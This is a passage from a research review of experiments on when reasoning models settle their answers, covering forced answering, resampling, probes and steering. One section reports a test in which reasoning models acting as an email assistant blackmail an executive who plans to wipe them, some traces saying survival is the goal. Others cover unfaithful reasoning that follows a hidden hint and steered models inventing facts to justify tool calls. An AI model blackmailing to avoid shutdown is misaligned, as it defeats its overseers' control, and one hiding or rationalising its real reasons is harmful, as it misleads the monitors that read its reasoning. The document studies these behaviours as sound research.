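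OpenAI's o3-mini then checked the traces for flaws by splitting each one into separate statements and testing every statement against the question and the earlier statements in the trace. The table gives the average number of flaws per trace, separately for rank correlations above and below 0.4.

| Questions | Early commitment | Gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
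| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law-school admission (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories and puzzles (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

On the commonsense questions, early-committed traces had flaws much more often than gradual ones, even when the final answer was correct. Among correct answers, with the dividing line at 0.5, 12.5% of the early-committed traces had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the gradual ones. The pattern also held when DeepSeek-R1 checked the traces. On GPQA and MuSR, early commitment went with only about a tenth more flaws, and MuSR is the only set for which the paper does not report the pattern at every dividing line. The link seems real but strong only on the easiest of the four sets.

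Some of it may come from how Gai and colleagues measured confidence. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the trace's own reasoning, which accounted for about half of the flaws in the early-committed commonsense traces. Suppose a trace argues for option D and then ends with A. Answers forced before the end will tend to be D, so agreement with the final answer won't climb. The rank correlation will then be low, which can put the trace in the early-committed group even if the model never committed to A early on.

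The labels are also questionable. In the paper's main example, a commonsense question asks which ideas a man called James might dislike. According to the trace, he would probably favour a "control model", and the model answers "manual". Forced answers matched "manual" at least 92% of the time at every cut, so the model appears to have settled on it early. The paper labels this answer as contradicting the reasoning, but by the paper's own description the two are consistent, because if James would favour the control model, that option is the wrong answer to a question about what he would dislike.

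Gai and colleagues also found a more extreme case while training a small model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. At some points in training, the model wrote no reasoning and gave only the final equation. When asked to write out its thinking, one such version solved 59 of 100 problems, while a version that normally reasoned at length solved 98. The checker found 169 flaws in the first version's traces and 2 in the second's. Some of the gap may exist because the instruction to reason took the model outside what it had practised, but the flawed traces probably show what reasoning looks like when training has disconnected it from the answer.

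None of these comparisons establishes that committing early to an answer causes bad reasoning, because a question that confuses a model could produce both. Testing whether it does requires changing how early models commit, which Gai and colleagues attempted by rewarding models during training for becoming confident gradually.

### Interrupted answers and finished ones

Stopping a model can alter its answer. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words they add after the cut push the model to commit to an answer it might otherwise have reconsidered. Ballon and colleagues found that formatting caused Qwen3-8B's accuracy to drop sharply between 90% of the trace and the end. In 27% of its traces, the model had used a formatting command for presenting a final answer, which biased the forced answer toward option A. The drop therefore does not show that further reasoning changed the model's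 answer.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports tests of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model that writes out its working but is not the reasoning version of Olmo. On 100 addition problems, the fully trained model got 98% right when it answered immediately, 17% when it was made to answer two-thirds of the way through its working, and 95% when it completed the working.

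The model could still add, since 97 of the 100 traces in the first test reached the right total when allowed to finish. But two-thirds of the way through a sum, the text is full of partial results, and a model forced to answer at that point may well give one of them. On longer sums, at most 19% of the forced answers were correct by the halfway point and stayed correct from then on.

Interrupting the reasoning can also make a wrong answer look more firmly fixed than it is. Ballon and colleagues saw this when they gave one model's failing traces to another, usually stronger, model. The table gives their results on GPQA Diamond, with ranges across model pairs.

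| Share of the trace supplied | Correct when answering at once | Correct after further reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21–34% | 43–68% |
| 80% | 16–25% | 26–50% |

The second model recovered less often when it was given more of the mistaken reasoning. When given 80% of the trace, it still repeated the original wrong answer 30% to 57% of the time after reasoning further. Because a different model continued the reasoning, these figures don't measure how often a model recovers from its own mistakes.

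## Experiments that restart the reasoning many times from the same point

Interrupting a model's reasoning to force an answer can change the answer. Resampling avoids this by letting the model finish many times from the same point in its reasoning. Repeating this from later points shows how the distribution of outcomes changes as the reasoning gets longer.

In the coat example, 11 of 20 continuations might end at £96 if they start just after the trace gives the raised price as £120. If 19 of 20 end there when they start one sentence later, that extra sentence seems to have settled the answer. Each continuation includes all the reasoning the model still has to do, so the method takes a lot of compute, and researchers are tempted to run fewer continuations.

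### How sampling noise invents turning points

If an answer has a true probability p and the model continues S times, the standard error of the estimated probability is √(p(1 − p)/S). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many continuations. The table shows this for an answer whose true probability is 50% at two neighbouring cuts, so any difference between the two estimates is noise.

| Continuations per cut | Standard error | Chance that the two estimates differ by 20 points or more |
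|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 27% |
| 80 | 6 points | 1% |
| 320 | 3 points | under 0.001% |

With 20 continuations from each cut, a difference of 30 percentage points appears by chance 8% of the time. A trace with 100 cuts would show about eight such jumps even if the underlying probability never changed, and a reader could probably think of a reason why the sentence next to the largest jump mattered.

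Sampling noise can also shift the measured commitment point. With the 16 continuations and 80% threshold that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used, an answer with a steady true probability of 85% will fall below the threshold in about one estimate in five. A single low estimate late in the trace therefore makes the model appear to commit later than it did.

### Forking points

Bigelow and colleagues introduced this kind of analysis to look for forking tokens, single tokens that send the text towards a different outcome. At each position in a GPT-3.5 response, they took every token with at least a 5% chance of coming next, up to ten, and ran 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. Analysing one response took about a million tokens.

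They did this for roughly 30 questions in each of seven tasks and used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes in the outcome distribution. The test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, 43% of responses to exam questions, about 30% of responses to mathematics word problems, and none of the responses to a task about coin flips. Where there was no abrupt change, the model had usually favoured one answer confidently from the start.

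Some forks are easy to understand. In one physics question, the answer was undecided until the model began to write a value for an acceleration. It had a 54% chance of writing "9", which led to 9.8, and a 29% chance of writing "8", which would have begun the correct answer, 8.9. The equation the model had written one sentence earlier gives 8.9, so its working was right and it went wrong only when it sampled that digit. Other forks are stranger, such as one in a word problem about electricity use, where the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

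With 30 continuations per token, some apparent forks could be noise. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forking Fast* on a much larger scale, with 1.77 billion tokens of text. They ran 200 continuations for each likely next token, and 1,000 on two questions. The experiments used 100 multiple-choice exam questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, one a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

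Most of the fluctuation disappeared. The outcome distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, with a few sharp changes between them. The remaining noise shrank with the number of continuations almost exactly as expected from the square-root rule, with a slope of −0.49 on a log-log plot compared with the expected −0.5. So for these models, most of the text made little difference to the answer, and much of the narrowing happened in a few places.

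Because neighbouring positions usually have similar outcome distributions, *Forking Fast* also proposes pooling their counts between forks. With five continuations per token, pooling was as accurate as using about 22 times as many continuations without pooling, though unpooled counts were slightly better at the largest forks. Near forks, the error more than doubled when the reasoning was cut at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth, a gap wide enough to miss the fork.

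It is unclear how far these results extend. Both models are small, the questions had only four options, and the continuations stopped at 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other, while current reasoning models can write many thousands. A sharp change also isn't always a change of answer. In one of the reasoning model's traces, the sharp change marked the point where continuations stopped reaching any answer. An AI agent carried out the research and wrote the paper's first draft under human direction.

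The chance of eventual success may change less steadily on harder problems. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) tracked this chance through reasoning traces on AIME 2024 problems and found sharp falls as well as sharp rises. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B followed a tangent that lowered its chances. They recovered when it identified the problem's symmetry in x and y, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. These recoveries show that the model could still move away from its early steps.

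### Which sentences move the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked what kind of sentence causes these changes. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and chose ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that its answer would not be settled at the start. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace, averaging 144 sentences, and ran 100 continuations from every sentence.

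To measure a sentence's importance, the researchers compared the model's final answers when it kept the sentence with its final answers when it wrote something else in its place. The model often just paraphrased the sentence, which doesn't show whether the content mattered, so they counted only replacements that a sentence-similarity program scored as clearly different in meaning.

Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, had the largest effect on the answer. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but had much less effect. Under forced answering, calculations ranked highest instead. These results are compatible because a calculation supplies a number the model needs before it can answer, but once the model has chosen a method, it will nearly always do that calculation anyway.

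In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, the model planned to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the chance rose sharply, long before the trace reached 19. Forced answering did not detect this change, because the model had chosen a method that would give the right answer but had not yet carried it out.

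Bogdan and colleagues also measured how one sentence affects the chance of another, and one of their incorrect traces shows how a model can check its work and still miss an error. The question was how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model counted 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49, and got a total of 187. Writing that total lowered the chance of a later sentence about rechecking the fours by 22 percentage points. When the model then remarked that the difference between the two counts seemed large, the chance of several checking sentences rose by at least about 25 points. But the recheck that the analysis singled out was of the hundreds place, where the count was already right, and the model's final answer was wrong.

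The ranking of sentence types held up in a second model, with 8 billion parameters, but that test used the same ten problems. The estimates are also unreliable for sentences the model nearly always writes in some form, because few of the 100 continuations replace them with something substantially different.

### What the model would have written instead

A model can also bring back an idea after a researcher removes the sentence that expresses it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, then compared the outcomes with those of the original trace. They call the number of rounds this takes the sentence's resilience.

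Researchers applied this method to a test in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Four reasoning models each supplied 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Some traces contained statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like the motive. But those statements disappeared after one to four rounds of replacement, and removing them barely changed the outcome. The outcome distributions with and without them differed by a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, which for two equally likely outcomes corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points. Removing sentences that formed a plan had more effect. When the researchers replaced each sentence only once, all types looked about equally important, because the model could restore whatever was missing.

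The same problem affects experiments that insert text. A model may ignore a researcher's sentence if it would never have produced that sentence at that point. Macar and colleagues compared inserted sentences from four sources. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested another approach, and the table shows what came immediately after them.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
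|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| The same model, in a different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| The same model, resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail test, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but about the same share of each changed its plan. The difference was clearer in the final decision, where sentences from the first three sources left the blackmail rate almost unchanged, while some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated blackmail. An experiment that used only handwritten doubts would have overstated how firmly the model was committed.

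In mathematics, by contrast, the model ignored the researchers' sentences least often and resampled sentences most often, perhaps because a correction to a calculation makes sense wherever it comes from. Inserting text the model didn't write may therefore be a smaller problem for tests that plant errors in mathematics than for tests involving decisions.

Resampling is needed to measure a sentence's effect on the answer, because a sentence can often accompany an answer without causing it. When Qwen3-8B assessed job applicants in the same paper, traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time. But the sentence itself had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points.

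### Recoverable answers and forced answers

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, cut reasoning traces from five model configurations at every tenth of their length. From each cut, they sampled eight continuations and also forced the model to answer immediately. They considered the answer recoverable from the first cut where at least six of the eight continuations were correct, or seven for models with their thinking mode turned off. Between 52% and 88% of the tokens came after that point.

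With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, 70% of 500 mathematics problems were recoverable from the first tenth of the trace, but only 34% of forced answers at that point were correct. One problem was to find the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations from the first tenth reached −50, while the forced answer was 50 and stayed wrong through 80% of the trace. Another problem was to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), where f(x) = 2ˣ. The continuations all gave the correct answer, 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications of f.

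Resampling would therefore suggest that the model committed to its answer to the first problem in the first tenth of the trace or earlier, while forced answering would suggest that it committed somewhere in the last fifth. As with long multiplication, the answer was predictable well before the model could state it.

Wang and Zhu's own checks support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the models know the answer before they can say it. Continuations from the first tenth of the original traces averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 left in those traces, so the model still had nearly all of the reasoning to do. The prefix also hardly helped. On problems the model could solve at least sometimes, these continuations were correct 89.0% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a majority vote over eight attempts from scratch, so most of these answers were predictable before the model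 wrote anything.

A more detailed test on 50 problems supports the same conclusion. After 2% of the trace, about 60 tokens, 90% of continuations reached the correct answer, but only 32% of answers were correct when the model was forced to answer immediately. Halfway through, 88% of continuations and 91% of forced answers were correct. The expected outcome had hardly changed, but the model had now written most of what it needed to state the answer.

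This also affects how to read the range of 52% to 88%. The earliest cut is at 10%, so a problem the model would always have solved counts as having 90% of its tokens after the answer became recoverable. The highest figures, 85% to 88%, come from programming problems and are close to that maximum, so nearly all the problems in the calculation passed at the first cut. Many of the tokens that come after the answer is predictable may still be the reasoning that produces it.

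The prefix may matter more on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, voting over eight attempts from scratch was 14 to 20 points less accurate than voting over continuations. But the vote over attempts from scratch was also less accurate than a single attempt, when it should normally be at least as accurate, so something else may have lowered its score.

On the mathematics problems, the share of correct continuations from Qwen3-32B fell from 81% at the halfway cut to 68% at the 90% cut. By the averaging rule described earlier, the average over randomly drawn traces should stay the same at every cut, so this fall does not show that too much reasoning does damage. It may instead reflect a limit on the length of continuations, which Wang and Zhu describe as twice the remaining trace. Late in a trace, that limit leaves little room to finish a correction. Better evidence of damage comes from 29 problems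 on which stopping early corrected an error by Qwen3-8B, because the full trace had reached the right answer and then replaced it.

### Settled answers, right and wrong

Resampling can show that the text so far has settled the outcome, provided the answers varied more before that text. It doesn't show whether the settled answer is right or whether the model reached it carefully. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* restarted traces three-quarters of the way through and checked whether the original answer came back. Across 20 pairings of model and test, correct answers returned 45% to 96% of the time and wrong ones 14% to 62%. So in most pairings, most wrong answers could still change late in the trace.

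These figures cover only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Wrong answers may be more stable on problems a model never solves. On 17 mathematics problems that Qwen3-32B got wrong, Wang and Zhu found that agreement among continuations rose from 67% after a tenth of the trace to 87% at the halfway point. On two of the 17, at least six of the eight continuations already agreed after the first tenth. The early reasoning may have locked the model into its answer, or the model may make the same mistake on nearly every attempt. Comparing these continuations with fresh attempts at the same problems would help distinguish the two explanations.

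To test whether bad reasoning settled an answer, researchers need to know what went wrong. Macar and colleagues introduced a known source of error by telling a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They chose 40 questions on which this hint worked and, for each, a reasoning trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, kept part of the trace, and let the model continue.

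The model chose the professor's option more often when they kept more of the trace, even though the hint was gone. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, unlike the sharp forks in the earlier experiments. Another sign of the bias was that the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

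## Experiments that read and alter the model's internal state

Resampling shows that an answer is often predictable before the model has written any reasoning. The answer may already be fixed in the model's internal state, or the question may make one outcome likely. To tell these apart, researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. Probes use those numbers to predict properties such as the final answer, and steering changes the numbers while the model runs.

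### How probes and steering work

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at every token each layer outputs a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a simple probe for yes-or-no questions, a researcher runs the model on several hundred questions, records one layer's activations at the same point in each prompt, and notes the model's eventual answer. The researcher then averages the activations that led to "yes" and subtracts the average of those that led to "no". The result, w, is the direction that separates the two answers.

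Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for yes and (1, 3) for no. Then w is (2, −2). The probe scores a new activation by the cosine of the angle between it and w. An activation of (1, 2) scores −0.32, so the probe predicts no. Steering adds a multiple of w to the activation. For example, adding half of w turns (1, 2) into (2, 1), which scores 0.32. If the model then answers yes more often, the direction influences the answer and isn't just correlated with it.

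Probing and steering both need controls. A probe could memorise its training examples, so researchers test it on new questions and train a second probe on random labels, which should do no better than chance. Steering could change answers just by disrupting the model's computation, so researchers also shift the activations by the same amount in an unrelated direction.

### When the answer becomes readable

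Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b. They compared three ways of predicting a model's eventual answer from an unfinished trace: a probe, forced answering and a monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it expected the model to give, or declined if the text gave no sign of one. A prediction counted as accurate if it matched the model's eventual answer, even if that answer was wrong.

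Probes that read one token at a time matched R1's eventual answer only 32% of the time on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of four-option exam questions. Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes, which learn to weight and combine the activations of all the tokens so far. Their accuracy, averaged over every point in the trace, was 88%, compared with 28% for attention probes trained on random labels.

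On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this difference between the benchmarks by measuring how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises than the other two methods' accuracy.

| Difference in slope | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond |
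|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

Some researchers call reasoning performative when the model's internal state already strongly favours an answer but the text doesn't reveal it. Goodfire, the company behind much of this work, adds in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word doesn't imply deception.

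The figures in the table measure how the gap between the probe and the monitor changes, not how large it is. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead throughout, the difference in slope would be zero. The 0.012 for R1 on GPQA Diamond therefore shows that the probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate, but the probe may still have detected information that was missing from the text. The contrast between the two tests is also much weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose figure for GPQA Diamond is about half its figure for MMLU-Redux.

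The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, so their slow rise on GPQA Diamond could partly reflect poor transfer to new material. But forced answering, which needs no training, gives nearly the same figure for R1, so poor transfer probably doesn't explain R1's result.

On MMLU-Redux, a probe can read R1's answer early in its reasoning, and this seems mostly harmless. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Further reasoning would rarely have improved these answers.

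They also asked whether backtracking is part of the performance. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident at every step. The monitor labelled 2.0% of the steps in those traces as backtracking, sudden realisations or reconsiderations, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. The abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large belief shifts is too strong for a twofold difference. The other traces could also include some without a large shift, because a single step below 90% confidence was enough to put a trace in that group.

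The timing of reconsiderations is less consistent. With R1 on MMLU-Redux, they were twice as common in the ten steps after a sharp change in the probe's prediction as elsewhere. On GPQA Diamond, that pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for gpt-oss-120b. The results also changed substantially when Boppana and colleagues altered the number of steps or how large a change had to be to count as sharp. A "wait" is therefore some evidence of uncertainty in the trace as a whole, but a poor guide to when the favoured answer changed.

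### Answers readable before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, applied the probe earlier, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested five non-reasoning chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher on the probe than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

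They also tested how much the answer depended on the written reasoning. For a sample of correct answers, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
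|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1 point | 7% | 68% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 0 points | 1% | 18% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.910 | 9 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 10 points | 6% | 32% |

Probes worked best on the tasks where reasoning helped least. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that models work out their answers to the logic task during the reasoning. The comparison between models on that task fits this interpretation less well. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning, the most of any model, and also had the best probe, at 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning and had the worst probe, at 0.688.

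Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a different kind of choice in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Given a request and a list of software tools, each model could call a tool or reply in words. On two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL, a simple probe predicted the choice before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9 for both models. The probe's accuracy dropped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and recovered by the end. Its first and last predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

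### Forecasts and decisions

A high AUC doesn't show that the model has made a decision, because a probe trained to predict the answer can use any information that helps, including features of the question. In When2Call, some requests come with no tools, and others with tools that can't do what the user wants. A probe that detected whether a suitable tool was available would predict most choices well, just as a person could from reading the request. It could do so even if the model had not yet done any of the relevant reasoning.

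Cox and colleagues' probes also seem to detect something broader than a chosen answer. The researchers translated the probe directions back into words and found general concepts such as "impossible" and "inappropriate" among the closest matches, along with much noise. A question about soldiers with iPhones might well evoke "impossible" as the model reads it, which would incline the model towards an answer without necessarily fixing it. On the anachronism questions, the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly in advance, yet misleading reasoning changed it in 68% of cases.

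Even a confident probe can be wrong about the trace's final answer. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, the question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. After R1 had considered every option, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in R1's reasoning, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

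A probe applied partway through a reasoning trace may also be detecting which answer the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate the text would name and the other to predict the final answer. They tested both on artificial logic puzzles with several named candidates, at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate. The first probe identified the upcoming candidate 97% of the time, against 23% by chance. The second identified the final answer only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. The second probe could detect a final-answer signal that Han and colleagues added artificially, even at a tenth of full strength, so its low score wasn't simply due to an inability to detect such signals.

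The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens earlier, 39% four tokens earlier and 86% one token earlier. Taken alone, the 86% figure could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had already settled on its answer.

But Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU, their final-answer probe beat the best constant guess by 63 points, and the next-mention probe beat it by only 23. The final-answer probe could predict the answer before the trace had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was tracking the model's eventual answer rather than the correct one. The model, task, probe and choice of positions all differed from the first experiment,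 so it is unclear what caused the reversal. The MMLU result is good evidence that reasoning models carry early information about their eventual answers, but it doesn't establish that those answers are fixed.

The car-wash study, *Committed Before Reasoning*, adds weak evidence. It used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen3-8B's internal state just before it committed to walking or driving. The second model's output was "walk" for 10 of the 16 traces that went on to recommend walking, and for five of the six that correctly recommended driving. If those five readings are right, Qwen3-8B initially favoured the wrong answer and then switched. However, the evidence is limited to six traces on one question, and the readings depended heavily on the wording of the question given to the second model. When the text already included Qwen3-8B's recommendation,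 the second model identified "walk" in 2 of 16 traces if asked openly what answer Qwen3-8B would give, and in 11 if asked to choose between walking and driving.

The study is more useful for showing how a token limit can make error rates look too low. In the first run, responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and thinking mode appeared to help, with wrong answers in 45% to 95% of traces depending on the condition. But 31 traces had hit the limit before reaching an answer, so they didn't count as wrong. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every trace finished, the error rate rose to between 85% and 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

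The same problem can affect any study that limits the length of a trace, because the model is often still undecided in the traces that reach the limit. Raising the limit doesn't always solve it. Han and colleagues allowed a small reasoning model 4,096 tokens for each GPQA Diamond question, and it answered only 15 of 198, too few to analyse.

### What steering adds

Cox and colleagues tested whether their probe's direction affects the model's answer or merely accompanies it. They took questions the model had answered correctly and added the direction to its activations at every token it generated. Across their chat models, this changed answers more often than adding equally strong random directions did. The difference was clearest in the larger models, because random directions affected them less.

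The changed answers came with different kinds of bad reasoning. In one case, the model justified its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In another, it correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that "limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that such coherent failures rule out a general breakdown in reasoning, but their own labels make this less convincing. A breakdown would roughly look like false premises combined with a conclusion that doesn't follow, and they found both in 108 of the 200 steered responses they drew at random to check the labelling.

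Steering also failed on the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried, gpt-oss-20b. On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted the model's answer with an AUC above 0.9, but pushing along the probe's direction changed hardly any more answers than pushing in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models. They built a steering direction from activations recorded before the reasoning and used it either to suppress tool calls the model would have made or to induce calls it wouldn't have made. They report that this flipped 7% to 79% of choices. The table shows the results at the strongest setting, with each figure based on 100 requests.

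| Model and test | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, with activations of similar size, changed none of the choices. This is strong evidence that the effect is specific to calling tools.

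When steering induced a call, the model often justified it in its text. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. Under steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume set, and set it to 100. Two other language models classified how each steered response differed from the original. They agreed on 58 of Qwen3-4B's induced calls on When2Call, and in 53 of those they judged that the model had invented facts or intentions to support the call. They agreed on 27 of its suppressed calls, and in 18 of those they judged that the main change was extra hedging and repeated re-evaluation. The claim that the text rationalises a flipped choice therefore holds much better for induced calls than for suppressed ones.

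These experiments show that the directions can influence behaviour, but they don't show when the model normally decides. Both teams steered the model throughout its response, which could change the final choice whether or not the model had already made one before it started reasoning. Qwen3-4B's choices also flipped more often when it reasoned first than when it answered directly (49% against 18% for suppression on When2Call), but this could be because longer responses give steering more tokens to act on.

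Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention also affects the tokens in which the model states its answer, so it may bias the answer directly. They propose stopping the intervention just before those tokens. Intervening only before the first reasoning token would test early commitment more directly. If the answer still flipped, the model's state before reasoning would have some influence on it.

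In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues could often change which candidate Qwen3.5-4B named next, but this had little effect on its final answer. They replaced the activation from just before the model named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. They also tried to steer the final answer itself, but this changed none of 400 answers, even at the point where the model was about to write it, so they drew no conclusion from that test.

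### Why studies disagree about difficulty

Boppana and colleagues found less early commitment on the harder of their two tests. Scalena and colleagues concluded that the model family matters more than difficulty. Gai and colleagues found that early commitment grows with difficulty after reinforcement learning. The three studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | What made questions harder | Traces included | Measure of early commitment |
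|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | Graduate-level science instead of general exam questions | Included questions the model could answer at once | How far the text lags behind the probe or forced answer |
| Scalena and colleagues | Differences between four sets of problems | Only traces in which reasoning greatly raised confidence in the correct answer | Where the largest jump in confidence occurs |
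| Gai and colleagues | More and larger numbers in the arithmetic game Countdown | Traces from models trained on the game | Whether forced answers improve steadily |

The choice of traces probably explains much of the disagreement between the first two studies. In Boppana and colleagues' data, the clearest cases of early commitment are questions whose answers the model can recall before it starts reasoning. Scalena and colleagues excluded most such traces. On the remaining problems, the model has to work out the answer, and how much it writes afterward may depend mainly on how it was trained.

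The two sets of results also overlap more than the conclusions do. On the same GPQA Diamond questions, Boppana and colleagues' measure differed widely between models, at 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.012 for R1. Scalena and colleagues suggest that complex tasks may leave less room for performative reasoning, because the model spends more of the trace choosing between answers.

Gai and colleagues instead study what a model learns when its training problems are hard. They describe two opposing effects. Hard problems penalise early commitment more, which should favour gradual reasoning. But before training, the model rarely reasons gradually on hard problems, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs sometimes. In their experiments, the second effect was stronger. This is compatible with R1 reasoning gradually through hard science questions, because R1 had finished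 its training and could already reason at length.

The way Gai and colleagues scored forced answers in Countdown may add to the effect. They compared them with the correct answer instead of the model's own final answer, so if a model never finds the solution, its score stays near zero at every cut. They classify traces by rank correlation, which can put a trace with no steady rise in the early commitment category even if the model never settled on an answer. Models fail more often on harder problems, so some of the apparent growth in early commitment with difficulty could come from these failures.

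The findings on model size are more consistent. Gai and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to commit early, even before reinforcement learning. In Boppana and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Redux, average probe accuracy rose from 55% for a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion and 88% for the full model. But the smaller versions are other models trained to imitate R1, so size isn't the only difference between them. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the answers, which makes the same questions easier for them. Comparing models on questions they answer equally accurately without reasoning would test this. If a probe could still read the larger model's answer earlier, knowledge alone could not explain the difference.

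## Experiments that plant a wrong start or a wrong step

To test whether a model can still recover from a mistake, researchers put one into the text and let the model continue. A probe can't show this, though it can detect a likely answer early. Some experiments take the opening of a trace that ended in a wrong answer and have the model continue from it. Others insert one false step into sound reasoning and check whether the error carries through to the answer. In the coat problem, a failed opening might be a paragraph that treats both percentages as shares of £100, and a planted step might be the claim that a fifth of £120 is £26.

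The results seem to conflict. Models do much worse after a wrong start, yet reasoning models often recover from a planted wrong step almost every time.

### Openings from failed traces

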